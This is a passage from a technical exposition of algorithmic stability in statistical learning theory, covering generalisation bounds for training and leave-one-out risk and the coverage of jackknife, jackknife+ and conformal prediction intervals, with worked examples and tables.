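$$\mathbb{E}[(R - R_{\text{loo}})^2] \le \frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f, z) - \ell(f_{-i}, z)|,$$

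$$\mathbb{E}[(R - R_{\text{train}})^2] \le \frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(f, z_i) - \ell(f^{(i)}, z_i)|.$$

Here $f^{(i)}$ is again the model obtained by replacing example i with a fresh draw. The proof of the second line expands the square into products of losses at two points. All examples come from the same distribution, so swapping their names leaves every expectation unchanged. After suitable swaps, the products cancel except for three terms, each a change in loss at a replaced point multiplied by a number of absolute value at most M. The first line follows from applying the same algebra to a modified loss, which drops a point from the training set before scoring the model at that point.

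The term $M^2/(2n)$ remains even for a rule that ignores its data, because the average of n random losses still varies.

Chebyshev's inequality turns a mean squared error into a statement about most training sets: the probability that a quantity X exceeds ε is at most $\mathbb{E}[X^2]/\varepsilon^2$. Write $\beta_1$ for hypothesis stability and $\beta_2$ for pointwise hypothesis stability. Each of the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

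$$R \le R_{\text{loo}} + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 6Mn\beta_1}{2n\delta}}, \qquad R \le R_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 6Mn(\beta_1 + \beta_2)}{2n\delta}}.$$

This is Theorem 11 of Bousquet and Elisseeff with one correction. They print $12Mn\beta_2$ in the second bound, because of the mistake about replacement described earlier. The printed bound fails for a variant of the contrived rule given there. When the number of examples n is even, the variant predicts 1 at training inputs and 0 elsewhere, and when n is odd it does the reverse. If all labels are 1, removing a point never changes the loss at that point, so $\beta_2 = 0$ for every n. But for even n the training risk is 0 and the true risk is 1.

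The single-nearest-neighbour classifier has hypothesis stability of at most 1/n under the yes-or-no loss, whatever the distribution. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error rate therefore exceeds the leave-one-out error rate by at most 0.084, by the first bound. The second bound is of no use here, because the training error is zero and $\beta_2$ is as large as the expected leave-one-out error.

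The simple stability bound for a classifier that uses k neighbours is k/n, so the guarantee gets looser as k grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff call this counterintuitive, since a vote among many neighbours should be more robust to noise. They point out that Devroye and Wagner had a different bound on the leave-one-out error that does not depend on k. A loose bound may therefore be due more to the method of proof than to the classifier.

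Hypothesis stability is a demanding thing to add to $\beta_2$, and Rakhlin and colleagues give an alternative. Let $\beta_{\text{exp}}$ and $\beta_{\text{emp}}$ be the root-mean-square changes in the true risk and in the training risk when one example leaves. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - R_{\text{train}})^2] \le M(\beta_2 + 4\beta_{\text{exp}} + 2\beta_{\text{emp}}) + \frac{M^2}{n}.$$

The model may now change substantially at individual new points, as long as its overall true risk remains stable. For an algorithm that minimises training error, $\beta_{\text{emp}}$ is automatically at most M/(n − 1). The bound for training risk still includes a term for stability at the removed point. The leave-one-out bound has no such term because no model in it is evaluated on a point from its own training set.

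### A bound for nearly every training set

Chebyshev's inequality is wasteful when δ is small. Going from one failure in twenty to one in a million makes the slack 224 times larger. Uniform stability allows a much milder dependence, through McDiarmid's inequality. If replacing any one of n independent inputs never changes a quantity X by more than c, then

$$\mathbb{P}\{X - \mathbb{E}X \ge \varepsilon\} \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{nc^2}\right).$$

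Bousquet and Elisseeff apply this to $X = R - R_{\text{train}}$:

1. Replacing one example changes the true risk by at most 2β.
2. It changes the training risk by at most 2β + M/n. The losses at the other n − 1 points each change by at most 2β. The replaced example's own term can change by M, but it has weight 1/n.
3. So X changes by at most c = 4β + M/n.
4. By Lemma 7, the expected value of X is at most 2β.

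Setting the right-hand side of McDiarmid's inequality equal to δ gives their Theorem 12. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R \le R_{\text{train}} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound for leave-one-out risk is the same except that β replaces 2β in the second term. Strictly, it requires the stability constant for n − 1 examples, which is slightly larger. If β falls as 1/n, then nβ is constant and the slack falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If β falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the slack does not shrink.

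Ridge regression gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that no input is longer than 1 (in the kernel version, that the kernel of any input with itself is at most 1), that labels lie between 0 and 1, and that we clip predictions to the same range. With λ = 0.1, the published formula gives β = 20/n, or 0.002 for 10,000 examples. Squared loss is then at most 1, so M = 1 and 4nβ + M = 81. At 95 per cent confidence the square root is 0.0122, and the total slack is

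$$0.004 + 81 \times 0.0122 \approx 0.995.$$

The loss never exceeds 1, so at n = 10,000 the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With a million examples the slack is about 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 100 million examples.

But for the same β, the training risk and the leave-one-out risk differ by at most 0.002 at n = 10,000, whatever the training set. Almost all of the slack comes from bounding the difference between either estimate and the true risk. That bound is unnecessary if the only question is whether training risk can replace leave-one-out risk.

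The published formula can fail for ridge regression, and clipping the predictions after the fit does not fully fix it. With clipping, the constant that holds in every case is about 83/n. With this constant, the two estimates differ by at most 0.008 at n = 10,000, and the slack in Theorem 12 at a million examples rises to 0.41.

Support vector machines have a tighter guarantee because their loss grows only linearly with the error. These classifiers minimise a penalised loss that is zero for points on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. Under the same conditions on inputs and λ, the true error rate exceeds the training risk, measured with the margin loss, by at most 0.26 at n = 10,000. For both methods, the bound on this gap scales as $1/(\lambda\sqrt{n})$, so it does not approach zero if λ shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Bousquet and Elisseeff suspected that $1/\sqrt{\lambda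 n}$ was achievable and left it as an open problem.

### Allowing for exceptions

A single unusual training set can violate uniform stability. Kutin and Niyogi allowed exceptions by extending McDiarmid's inequality to quantities that occasionally change by a large amount, provided that the probability of such a change falls exponentially with n. They require the algorithm to have overlap stability as well as the cross-validation stability described earlier. Overlap stability means that replacing one example hardly changes the average loss on the other n − 1, which prevents large changes in the training risk. Together, the two conditions give an exponential bound like the one in Theorem 12.

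Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, instead measure the typical size of a change in loss by its moments, $(\mathbb{E}|\cdot|^q)^{1/q}$ for each q, where q = 1 gives hypothesis stability. If these moments do not grow too fast with q, large changes are rare, and the slack depends on δ only through its logarithm. Unlike uniform stability, these moments depend on the data distribution. The method covers ridge regression with unbounded labels, for which no uniform stability constant exists.

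Coefficients measured at new points are enough for leave-one-out risk, but for training risk Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári also need a second family, measured at the removed point. They prove that this family is necessary using Kutin and Niyogi's rule, which copies labels only from very close training points. As n grows, every coefficient of this rule at new points goes to zero and its leave-one-out risk converges to the true risk, but its training risk stays at zero. They bound the bias of the training risk by $\beta_1 + \beta_2$, the same sum as in the corrected Theorem 11.

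### Sanity-check bounds

Kearns and Ron (1997) had a more modest aim in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*. People use leave-one-out because they expect it to estimate true error better than training error does, but for most algorithms nobody had ruled out that it could be far worse. A sanity-check bound is a proof that, in the worst case, the leave-one-out estimate is not much worse than training error.

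The yardstick comes from Vapnik's theory of uniform convergence, which measures the complexity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a training error within

$$2\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2n/d) + 1) + \ln(9/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true error. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.19.

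If some classifier in the class is always right, hypothesis stability is enough for a sanity-check bound. An algorithm that fits its training data perfectly must then select something close to that classifier, with or without point i, so f and $f_{-i}$ are close. This argument fails if no classifier in the class is always right. If the class contains two very different classifiers with nearly the same true error, an algorithm that minimises training error may select the slightly worse one at first and switch to the better one when another example is added. Its predictions then change at many inputs, but its true risk hardly changes. This led Kearns and Ron to define error stability, which they require only for most training sets.

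Error stability alone does not make leave-one-out risk accurate, and it helps to see where complexity comes in:

- The expected leave-one-out risk equals the expected true risk with n − 1 examples. By error stability this is close to the true risk with n.
- For an algorithm that minimises training error, the leave-one-out risk is at least the training risk. If d is small compared with n, the training risk is seldom far below the true risk, and so neither is the leave-one-out risk.
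- An estimate that is right on average and seldom far too low cannot often be far too high.

Without a limit on complexity, this argument does not rule out a leave-one-out risk that is much too low on some training sets and much too high on others. When d is about as large as n, Vapnik's bound exceeds 1 and the second step fails. Kearns and Ron also proved lower bounds showing that, for algorithms that minimise training error, some dependence on d is unavoidable in the worst case. Their guarantees for leave-one-out risk also worsen faster as the required confidence rises, because they depend on a power of 1/δ, whereas Vapnik's bound for training error depends only on its logarithm. They show that in general no proof can remove this difference.

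### Sharper bounds

The factor n in 4nβ is the weak point of Theorem 12. McDiarmid's inequality allows for the largest possible effect of each replacement, which gives a combined spread of order $\beta\sqrt{n}$, although the expected gap is at most 2β. Later proofs first average the model's loss over training sets. The contributions of the individual examples have mean zero around this average and largely cancel.

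*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) traces how the bounds improved. Let γ be the uniform stability constant for replacing a point, so γ ≤ 2β. All the bounds contain a sampling term of order $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, which stability cannot remove. The stability term was of order $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ in 2002. Feldman and Vondrák reduced it to $\sqrt{M\gamma\log(1/\delta)}$ in 2018. When γ is of order 1/(λn), this gives the $1/\sqrt{\lambda n}$ rate that Bousquet and Elisseeff had hoped for. Feldman and Vondrák reduced the term further to $\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ in 2019, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduced it to $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ in 2020.

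Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the remaining log n factor, which leaves $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$. They also constructed a stable algorithm whose gap is this large up to a constant factor, so uniform stability alone cannot give a better rate.

Rates leave out constants, which matter at realistic sample sizes. The table gives the slack between true risk and training risk in the ridge example, with β = 20/n and γ = 40/n. The third row applies Chebyshev's inequality to Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound on the mean squared gap, and the fourth uses their bound on higher moments.

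| Bound | n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 1,000,000, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 11, corrected | 0.49 | 0.049 | 11 |
| Theorem 12 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, mean square | 0.09 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, higher moments | 1.1 | 0.019 | 0.065 |

At n = 10,000 the mean-square bound reduces the slack from about 1 to 0.09, so Theorem 12 was vacuous there because its proof is loose, not because ridge regression generalises badly. The bound with the best rate doesn't help at that size because its constants are large. It is the tightest of the four with a million examples and an allowed failure probability of one in a million. At 95 per cent confidence, even the older Theorem 11 gives a tighter bound than Theorem 12.

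Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen refine the bound with a sampling term that depends on the variance of the loss, which is small when the true risk is small. If the true risk and γ are both of order 1/n, so is the total slack. They also treat algorithms with random seeds, requiring stability only in mean square over the seeds. For most training sets, the guarantee then bounds the root-mean-square gap over seeds, but the gap for a particular seed can still be larger.

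### Algorithms that simply minimise training error

Bousquet and Elisseeff warn that their method is "not at all suited" to algorithms that only minimise training error. Their bounds for the training and leave-one-out estimates are nearly identical, so both can be tight only when the estimates are close, and the training risk of such an algorithm is usually much too low. They think a stable algorithm has to make a fair number of training errors, though no more than label noise accounts for, to keep the model simpler.

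The warning applies only to some kinds of stability. Mukherjee, Niyogi, Poggio and colleagues (2006), in *Learning theory*, proved that for bounded losses a weak form of leave-one-out stability is enough for training risk to converge to true risk. They also showed that, for algorithms that minimise training error, this stability is equivalent to consistency, meaning that true risk converges to the lowest risk achievable within the class.

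Rakhlin and colleagues explain that minimisers are easier to handle than other algorithms in one respect, because their training risk is almost never much higher than their true risk. A minimiser's training risk is at most that of the best fixed model in the class. That model's training risk is close to its true risk, which is at most the true risk of f. If the minimiser's training risk also matches its true risk on average in the limit, it cannot often be much too low. Minimising training error over a small class, such as straight lines with two parameters, is therefore harmless when there is plenty of data.

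Minimising the training risk can fail completely in a rich class. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes a convex problem of choosing a vector h of length at most 1 in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each example hides each coordinate independently with probability 1/2, and the loss is the length of the part of h left visible. The best choice is h = 0, which has zero loss. But in any finite sample some coordinate is hidden in every example, so a vector of length 1 along that coordinate has a training risk of 0 and a true risk of 1/2. A small change to the loss makes the minimiser unique, and its true risk is then at least 1/2 for every sample size n, while h = 0 has a risk of 0.01. Penalising the length of h restores uniform stability, and if the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows, the true risk converges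 to the best possible.

An interpolating algorithm has zero training loss at every point, so removing point i changes the loss at i by the leave-one-out loss. The smallest constant for pointwise hypothesis stability therefore equals the expected true risk of a model trained on n − 1 points. If a tenth of all labels are flipped at random, no classifier can have a true risk below 0.1. An interpolating classifier then has a pointwise stability constant of at least 0.1, however many examples it trains on.

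## What stability implies for the coverage of prediction intervals

Stability keeps training risk and leave-one-out risk close, but both are averages, and an average does not determine how wide a prediction interval has to be. Suppose every new error has size 1 and every training residual has size 0.99. Under squared loss the two risks are 1 and 0.98, yet an interval with half-width 0.99 around the prediction never contains the label. Two sets of residuals can also have the same mean square but different quantiles. If 99 of 100 residuals are 0 and the other is 10, their mean square is 1, the same as if all 100 had size 1, but the 90 per cent quantile of their sizes is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

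Coverage depends on the whole distribution of errors, so a proof has to show that most individual residuals are close to what they would be at new points. It also has to account for small shifts, such as one from 1 to 0.99, usually by widening the interval slightly.

### Four intervals

The leave-one-out residual at point i has size $r_i = |Y_i - f_{-i}(X_i)|$. The jackknife interval is $f(X_{n+1}) \pm q$, where q is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the $r_i$. The naive interval uses the same rank among the sizes of the training residuals. Using n + 1 instead of n corrects for the finite sample.

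Barber and colleagues proposed the jackknife+, which also uses the leave-one-out models to predict at the new input. Subtracting $r_i$ from the prediction $f_{-i}(X_{n+1})$ for each i gives n lower values, and adding it gives n upper values. The interval runs from the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest lower value to the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest upper value.

The fourth method, the jackknife-minmax, is more conservative. Its interval runs from the smallest of the n leave-one-out predictions minus q to the largest plus q, so it always contains the jackknife+ interval.

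For the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 15, predicted by their mean, the ingredients are as follows.

| Number removed | Mean of the other three | Residual size | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 3 | 12 | −9 | 15 |

With a target of 80 per cent and n = 4, the ranks are 1 and 4, so the jackknife+ interval runs from −9 to 16. The naive interval runs from −3 to 15, the jackknife from −6 to 18 and the minmax from −9 to 20. The jackknife+ interval need not be symmetric around the full model's prediction of 6, and here its two ends come from different removed points. If removing a point hardly changed the prediction, the jackknife and jackknife+ intervals would be nearly the same.

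All these versions use absolute residuals. For skewed labels, one can instead use signed residuals and choose a separate error rate for each tail, and the guarantees of Barber and colleagues still hold.

### Guarantees for any algorithm

Without assumptions about the algorithm or the data, neither the naive nor the jackknife interval has any coverage guarantee. Barber and colleagues prove this with a variant of the memorising rule. Suppose all labels are 0 and inputs never repeat. The rule predicts 0 at its training inputs and the number of training examples everywhere else.

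With 100 examples, the full model predicts 100 at a new input. Each leave-one-out model predicts 99 at the point it did not see, so every leave-one-out residual is 99. The jackknife interval is 100 ± 99, or 1 to 199, which never contains the label, 0. The naive interval is just the single value 100, because all the training residuals are 0. The jackknife+ interval runs from 0 to 198 and always contains the label, because its centre and its residuals come from the same leave-one-out models.

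The jackknife fails in this example because it uses the errors of models trained on 99 points to set the interval around the prediction of a model trained on all 100, and that model is less accurate. A guarantee for all algorithms has to cover even an absurd one like this.

The jackknife+ interval contains the test label with probability at least 1 − 2α, for any algorithm and any distribution. The proof sets up a tournament among the n training points and the test point. In each game between two points, a model is trained on all the others, and the point where the model has the larger error wins. If the interval misses the test label, the test point must have won at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its games.

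Few points can have such a record, because they also play one another. With 99 training points and α = 0.1, there are 100 players, and a point must win at least 90 of its 99 games, so it can lose at most 9. Suppose s points do this. They play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, each with a loser, and have at most 9s losses in total. So s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s, which gives s ≤ 19. All 100 points come from the same distribution, so the test point is as likely as any other to be one of these s points. The interval therefore misses with probability at most 0.19, just under 2α.

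The factor of 2 cannot be removed in general. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which the coverage of the jackknife+ is at most $1 - 2\alpha + 6\sqrt{\log n / n}$, or about 82 per cent for α = 0.1 and a million points. In their case, prediction is difficult for a share of about 2α of the inputs and perfect for the rest. A new point from the difficult region typically has a larger error than all the easy points and about half of the difficult ones. These points make up a share 1 − α of the data, which is enough for the interval to miss the new point.

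The minmax interval always has coverage of at least 1 − α, but it is usually wider than necessary. Full conformal prediction has the same guarantee, also without assuming stability. For each candidate label y, it adds the new input with label y to the training data, refits the model, and keeps y if the new input's residual is no larger than the appropriate quantile of the other residuals. When y is the true label, all n + 1 residuals are exchangeable, so the guarantee holds. Except for a few methods with computational shortcuts, this requires a new fit for every candidate label at every new input.

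The jackknife+ needs n fits, which is also often too many. A variant called CV+ needs only K fits, because it splits the data into K groups and leaves out one group at a time. Its coverage is guaranteed to be at least $1 - 2\alpha - \sqrt{2/n}$, which is 78.6 per cent for n = 10,000 and α = 0.1. Each model trains on less data than in the jackknife+, so the intervals are likely to be slightly wider.

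### What stability adds

Out-of-sample stability, a limit on how far the prediction at a new point moves when one training point leaves, is enough to rescue the jackknife. If the algorithm has (ε, ν) out-of-sample stability, Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife interval widened by ε at each end satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\{|Y_{n+1} - f(X_{n+1})| \le q + \varepsilon\} \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\sqrt{\nu}.$$

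The proof compares the jackknife with an ideal method that knows the test point:

1. For each of the n + 1 points, train a model on the other n and let $s_i$ be the size of its error at the point left out. For the test point this is the error of f itself.
2. The n + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An interval built from the $s_i$ of the training points at level α′ = α + √ν therefore misses with probability at most α′.
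3. The jackknife has $r_i$ instead of $s_i$. The models behind these two errors differ only in whether they trained on the test point, and neither trained on point i. By out-of-sample stability, $s_i$ and $r_i$ differ by more than ε with probability at most ν.
4. The widened jackknife interval can fail to contain the ideal one only if $s_i$ exceeds $r_i + \varepsilon$ for at least √ν(n + 1) training points. The expected number of such points is at most νn, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most √ν.
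5. Adding the two failure probabilities gives α + 2√ν.

For the jackknife+ the same approach takes one more comparison. With a widening of 2ε, the bound is 1 − α − 4√ν.

The widening cannot be dropped. If the rule from the zero-coverage example predicts a thousandth of its number of examples instead of the number itself, removing a point changes the prediction at a new input by only 0.001, so the rule is very stable. But with 100 examples the jackknife interval is 0.1 ± 0.099, which still misses 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues set it as an exercise to show that the original interval can have zero coverage at any level of stability short of perfect stability.

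The loss of coverage is limited if the labels are spread out. If the density of the label given the input never exceeds c, the two strips added by widening the interval by ε on each side contain the label with probability at most 2εc, so the original interval covers the label with probability at most 2εc lower than the widened one. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, c is about 0.4, so widening by 0.05 on each side adds at most about 4 percentage points of coverage.

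For many methods ν is not small enough to make the bound useful. Bagging can need a lot of data to reach a useful bound. Keeping 2√ν at 0.1 requires a ν of 0.0025. With half the data in each bag, the guarantee of Soloff and colleagues then gives an ε of about 0.32 of the range of predictions for 1,000 training points, and about 0.01 for a million. With a million points, the jackknife interval, widened at each end by 1 per cent of the range, therefore covers at least 80 per cent of the time when the target is 90 per cent.

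The coverage guarantee for the naive interval also requires in-sample stability, which places the same limit on the change in the prediction at the removed point. Barber and colleagues prove that, under both conditions, the naive interval widened by 2ε has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. The extra step in the proof is that a leave-one-out residual can exceed the corresponding training residual by more than ε only if the prediction at that point moves by more than ε. By the counting argument above, this rarely happens at enough points to matter.

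Ridge regression satisfies both conditions with ν = 0. With inputs no longer than 1, labels between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, removing a point moves any prediction by at most about 42/n, provided the penalty keeps the same total weight. For n = 10,000, extending the naive interval by 0.0083 at each end is therefore enough to guarantee 90 per cent coverage. The 2002 bound on true risk was nearly vacuous in a similar example. The coverage result is much stronger because it averages over training sets and uses exchangeability, whereas the bound on true risk had to hold for nearly every training set.

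| Interval | Model fits | Any algorithm | Out-of-sample stability | Both kinds of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | none | none | about 1 − α |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | none | about 1 − α | about 1 − α |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | about 1 − α | about 1 − α |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | 1 − α | 1 − α | 1 − α |

The entries "about 1 − α" assume a small ν and either a slight widening or a bounded label density.

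### Stability as a substitute for refitting

A strict stability bound can also remove the need for the many refits in full conformal prediction. Suppose that adding the new input to the training data, with any candidate label y, changes no prediction of the original model f by more than τ. The refitted model's residual at the new input is then at least $|y - f(X_{n+1})| - \tau$, and its residual at each training point is at most τ larger than that of f. Every label that full conformal prediction would keep therefore lies in the naive interval widened by 2τ on each side. This wider interval requires only one fit and has the same guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage.

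The bound may also differ from point to point. One then adds $\tau_i$ to the training residual at point i, takes the quantile of these sums, and adds the bound for the new input. The intervals are wider at inputs where the bound is larger. The extra width reflects how far one example could move the prediction there, which may be unrelated to how noisy the labels are.

Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Ndiaye (2022) with shortcuts like these, under a stronger form of stability than the jackknife needs. They also conclude that the jackknife is not an assumption-free method, except with simple algorithms whose stability someone has proved, because its guarantee depends on stability and it has been proved that no test can certify stability from the data.

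### Ten nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour method has out-of-sample stability with ε = 0 and ν = k/n for every distribution, so its jackknife interval needs no widening. With k = 10, n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, √ν is 0.0316. The guaranteed coverage is

$$1 - 0.1 - 2(0.0316) \approx 0.837$$

for the jackknife and $1 - 0.1 - 4(0.0316) \approx 0.774$ for the jackknife+. The second figure is worse than useless, because the jackknife+ covers at least 80 per cent of the time without any stability at all. For k = 10, the stability bound overtakes the assumption-free one only above 16,000 training points.

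The loss comes mostly from the proof's use of Markov's inequality, which allows for the test point affecting a great many leave-one-out predictions at once. This cannot happen with nearest neighbours. With a single numerical input, the test point can be among the ten nearest neighbours of at most ten training points on each side, so at most 20 of the 10,000 residuals differ between the ideal method and the jackknife. This shifts the rank of the quantile by at most 20, so the coverage is at least 0.9 − 20/10,001, or 0.898.

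The naive interval's coverage depends on k. With k = 1 and continuously distributed labels, all training residuals are 0, so the naive interval has zero width and zero coverage, while the jackknife interval still has coverage of at least 88 per cent for n = 10,000. With k = 10 and labels between 0 and B, removing a training point changes the prediction at that point by at most B/10. The naive interval widened by B/10 therefore contains the jackknife interval, so its coverage is also at least 83.7 per cent.

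That widening allows for the worst case. Suppose instead that the labels are normal noise with variance σ², unrelated to the inputs. A training residual then has variance 0.9σ² and a new error has variance 1.1σ². In a large sample, the unwidened naive interval covers about 86 per cent of new labels instead of 90. Leave-one-out residuals have the same variance as new errors, so the jackknife interval's coverage is almost exactly 90 per cent.

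### Simulations near the limit of stability

Barber and colleagues tested the methods in a setting where least squares becomes unstable. They drew 100 training points with d independent standard normal inputs, for d from 5 to 200 in steps of 5. The label was a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance 1, with coefficients whose squares summed to 10. When several linear models fitted the data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest coefficients. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and they averaged the actual coverage on 100 test points over 50 repetitions.

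When the number of inputs, d, was well below the number of training points, 100, the jackknife and the jackknife+ both covered about 90 per cent of the time, with nearly identical widths. At d = 100, the coverage of the jackknife fell to around 50 per cent, and it stayed well below the target for d slightly above 100. The jackknife+ stayed at the target in this range, with only slightly wider intervals. The coverage of the minmax interval was above the target at every d.

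The coverage of the naive interval fell steadily as d grew and was 0 from d = 100 on, because the model then fits every training label perfectly. When d was far above 100, the jackknife worked well again. Barber and colleagues connect this to work by Hastie and others showing that the smallest-coefficient solution is stable when d is either small enough or large enough relative to n. A model that interpolates its training data, and so has uninformative training residuals, can therefore still have reliable leave-one-out residuals.

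On real data the differences were smaller. The team predicted crime rates in 1,994 communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts and the use of medical services by 33,005 people, each time training on 200 randomly chosen cases. They used ridge regression, random forests and small neural networks, with 20 random splits for each. The jackknife and jackknife+ both had coverage very close to 90 per cent. For the less stable methods, the jackknife+ intervals were slightly wider and had slightly higher coverage. The naive interval's coverage was too low in some settings. These experiments suggest that the jackknife's failure at d = n is unusual in practice, but they can't show how often it occurs.

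### The training set in hand

The guarantees above all average over training sets. Stability also helps with training-conditional coverage, though so far mainly in the limit of large samples.

Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, reach this result through Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound on the leave-one-out estimate. Let $\tilde F(s)$ be the probability, for the training set in hand, that the signed error at a new point is at most s. Let $\hat F(s)$ be the share of signed leave-one-out residuals that are at most s. If no two residuals are equal, the coverage of the jackknife interval differs from its target, apart from rounding, by at most

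$$2\sup_s |\hat F(s) - \tilde F(s)|.$$

For any fixed s, $\tilde F(s)$ is the true risk and $\hat F(s)$ is the leave-one-out risk under a loss that is 1 when the signed error is at most s and 0 otherwise. A bound on the mean squared error of leave-one-out risk therefore shows that the two are close at that s. The argument also requires the noise to have a bounded density, so that a small change in the prediction seldom changes the loss, and the model's errors to stay mostly within a limited range, so that closeness at each s extends to all s at once.

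A model does not have to be accurate to give reliable prediction intervals. Steinberger and Leeb point out that their bound involves a trade-off between accuracy and stability, so a more stable method may have larger errors. Their main application is linear regression in which the number of inputs p grows in proportion to n, with p/n approaching a limit below 1. The estimated coefficients then do not converge to the true ones, and intervals based on training residuals generally fail. The jackknife's coverage conditional on the training set still converges to the target for ordinary least squares and some other methods. The limit below 1 matters because Barber and colleagues observed that the jackknife fails when p equals n.

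Their finite-sample bound is weak because it shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Even with standard normal noise, perfect stability and no estimation error, it allows coverage to deviate by about 0.4 on average at n = 10,000. The theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, which rules out labels that are noisier for some inputs than for others.

The jackknife+ has no such guarantee for arbitrary algorithms. Bian and Barber showed that their worst case, described earlier, can occur with it. They also saw training-conditional coverage fail in simulations of plain linear regression with about as many inputs as data points, and conjectured that stability would prevent this failure. Liang and Barber (2025) proved the conjecture in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*.

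Their proof imagines m additional test points. If m is large, the share of them that the interval covers is close to the coverage for the training set in hand. To use exchangeability, the proof has to compare a model trained on n − 1 points with one trained on n + m − 1 points, so the prediction must be stable when m points arrive together. With $\beta_m$ for the expected change in the prediction at a new point, and a widening of γ, the probability of a miss is less than

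$$\alpha + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\min\{n, m\}}} + 2\left(\frac{2\beta_m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/3}$$

for all but a share $3\delta + (2\beta_m/\gamma)^{1/3}$ of training sets. A larger m shrinks the second term but usually increases $\beta_m$.

The cube root makes this bound very demanding. A version of the theorem based on probabilities applies directly to ten nearest neighbours. With a hundred million training points, m = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a target of 90 per cent, this version guarantees coverage of about 64 per cent for at least 91 per cent of training sets. Fitting on half of 10,000 points and taking residuals from the other half guarantees at least 88.3 per cent coverage for 95 per cent of training sets without assuming any stability, although the model is then trained on only half the data.

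In the limit, Liang and Barber need only ordinary stability, meaning stability to adding one training point. If the expected change in prediction goes to zero as n grows, widening the jackknife+ intervals by an amount that goes to zero more slowly gives the right coverage for nearly every training set. They prove a similar result for full conformal prediction, which requires stability at a point that belongs to both training sets, whereas in-sample stability, as defined earlier, concerns a point that only one of the two models has trained on.

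Amann, Leeb and Steinberger (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*, point out that the limit theorem for the jackknife+ keeps the data distribution fixed as n grows. The number of input variables therefore cannot grow with n, which excludes the high-dimensional problems where people most need such intervals. Their own theorem lets the distribution change with n. It requires out-of-sample stability and prediction errors that stay within a bounded range with high probability. Under these conditions, if the jackknife intervals are widened by any fixed amount, however small, their coverage in the limit is at least the target for nearly every training set, without any assumption about the noise density. If that density is bounded, the coverage converges to the target without widening.

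They also prove that, under stability, the jackknife has this property exactly when the jackknife+ does. Neither method gives shorter intervals for every algorithm. The jackknife+ has the advantage of keeping its 1 − 2α guarantee when stability fails.

Amann and colleagues then ask whether the jackknife needs stability. For symmetric algorithms whose predictions have moderately light tails, they split stability into two conditions. The variance of the prediction must stabilize as n grows, and the expected shift in the prediction from one more example must vanish. If the expected shift vanishes and the labels have similarly light tails, the jackknife works at all target levels if and only if the variance stabilizes. If the expected shift does not vanish even when averaged over points, the jackknife fails at some target level. They leave open the case where the shifts at individual points do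 not vanish but cancel on average.

The earlier rule that predicts 0 from an even number of examples and 1 from an odd number shows the second kind of failure. Suppose all labels are 0 and n is odd. The full model predicts 1, while every leave-one-out model predicts 0 and has a residual of 0. The jackknife interval is therefore the single value 1, which never contains the label, while the jackknife+ interval is the single value 0, which always does. Amann and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ only needs models that leave out different points to make similar predictions, which is a weaker condition that this rule satisfies.

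### Coverage at a single input

Even when coverage is right for the training set in hand, it is an average over inputs. When inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee the right coverage at every input for every distribution. Lei and Wasserman published an early proof of this in 2014. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that, even on well-behaved data, a method with such a guarantee would be no more informative than one that ignores the data and returns all possible labels with probability 1 − α and no labels otherwise.

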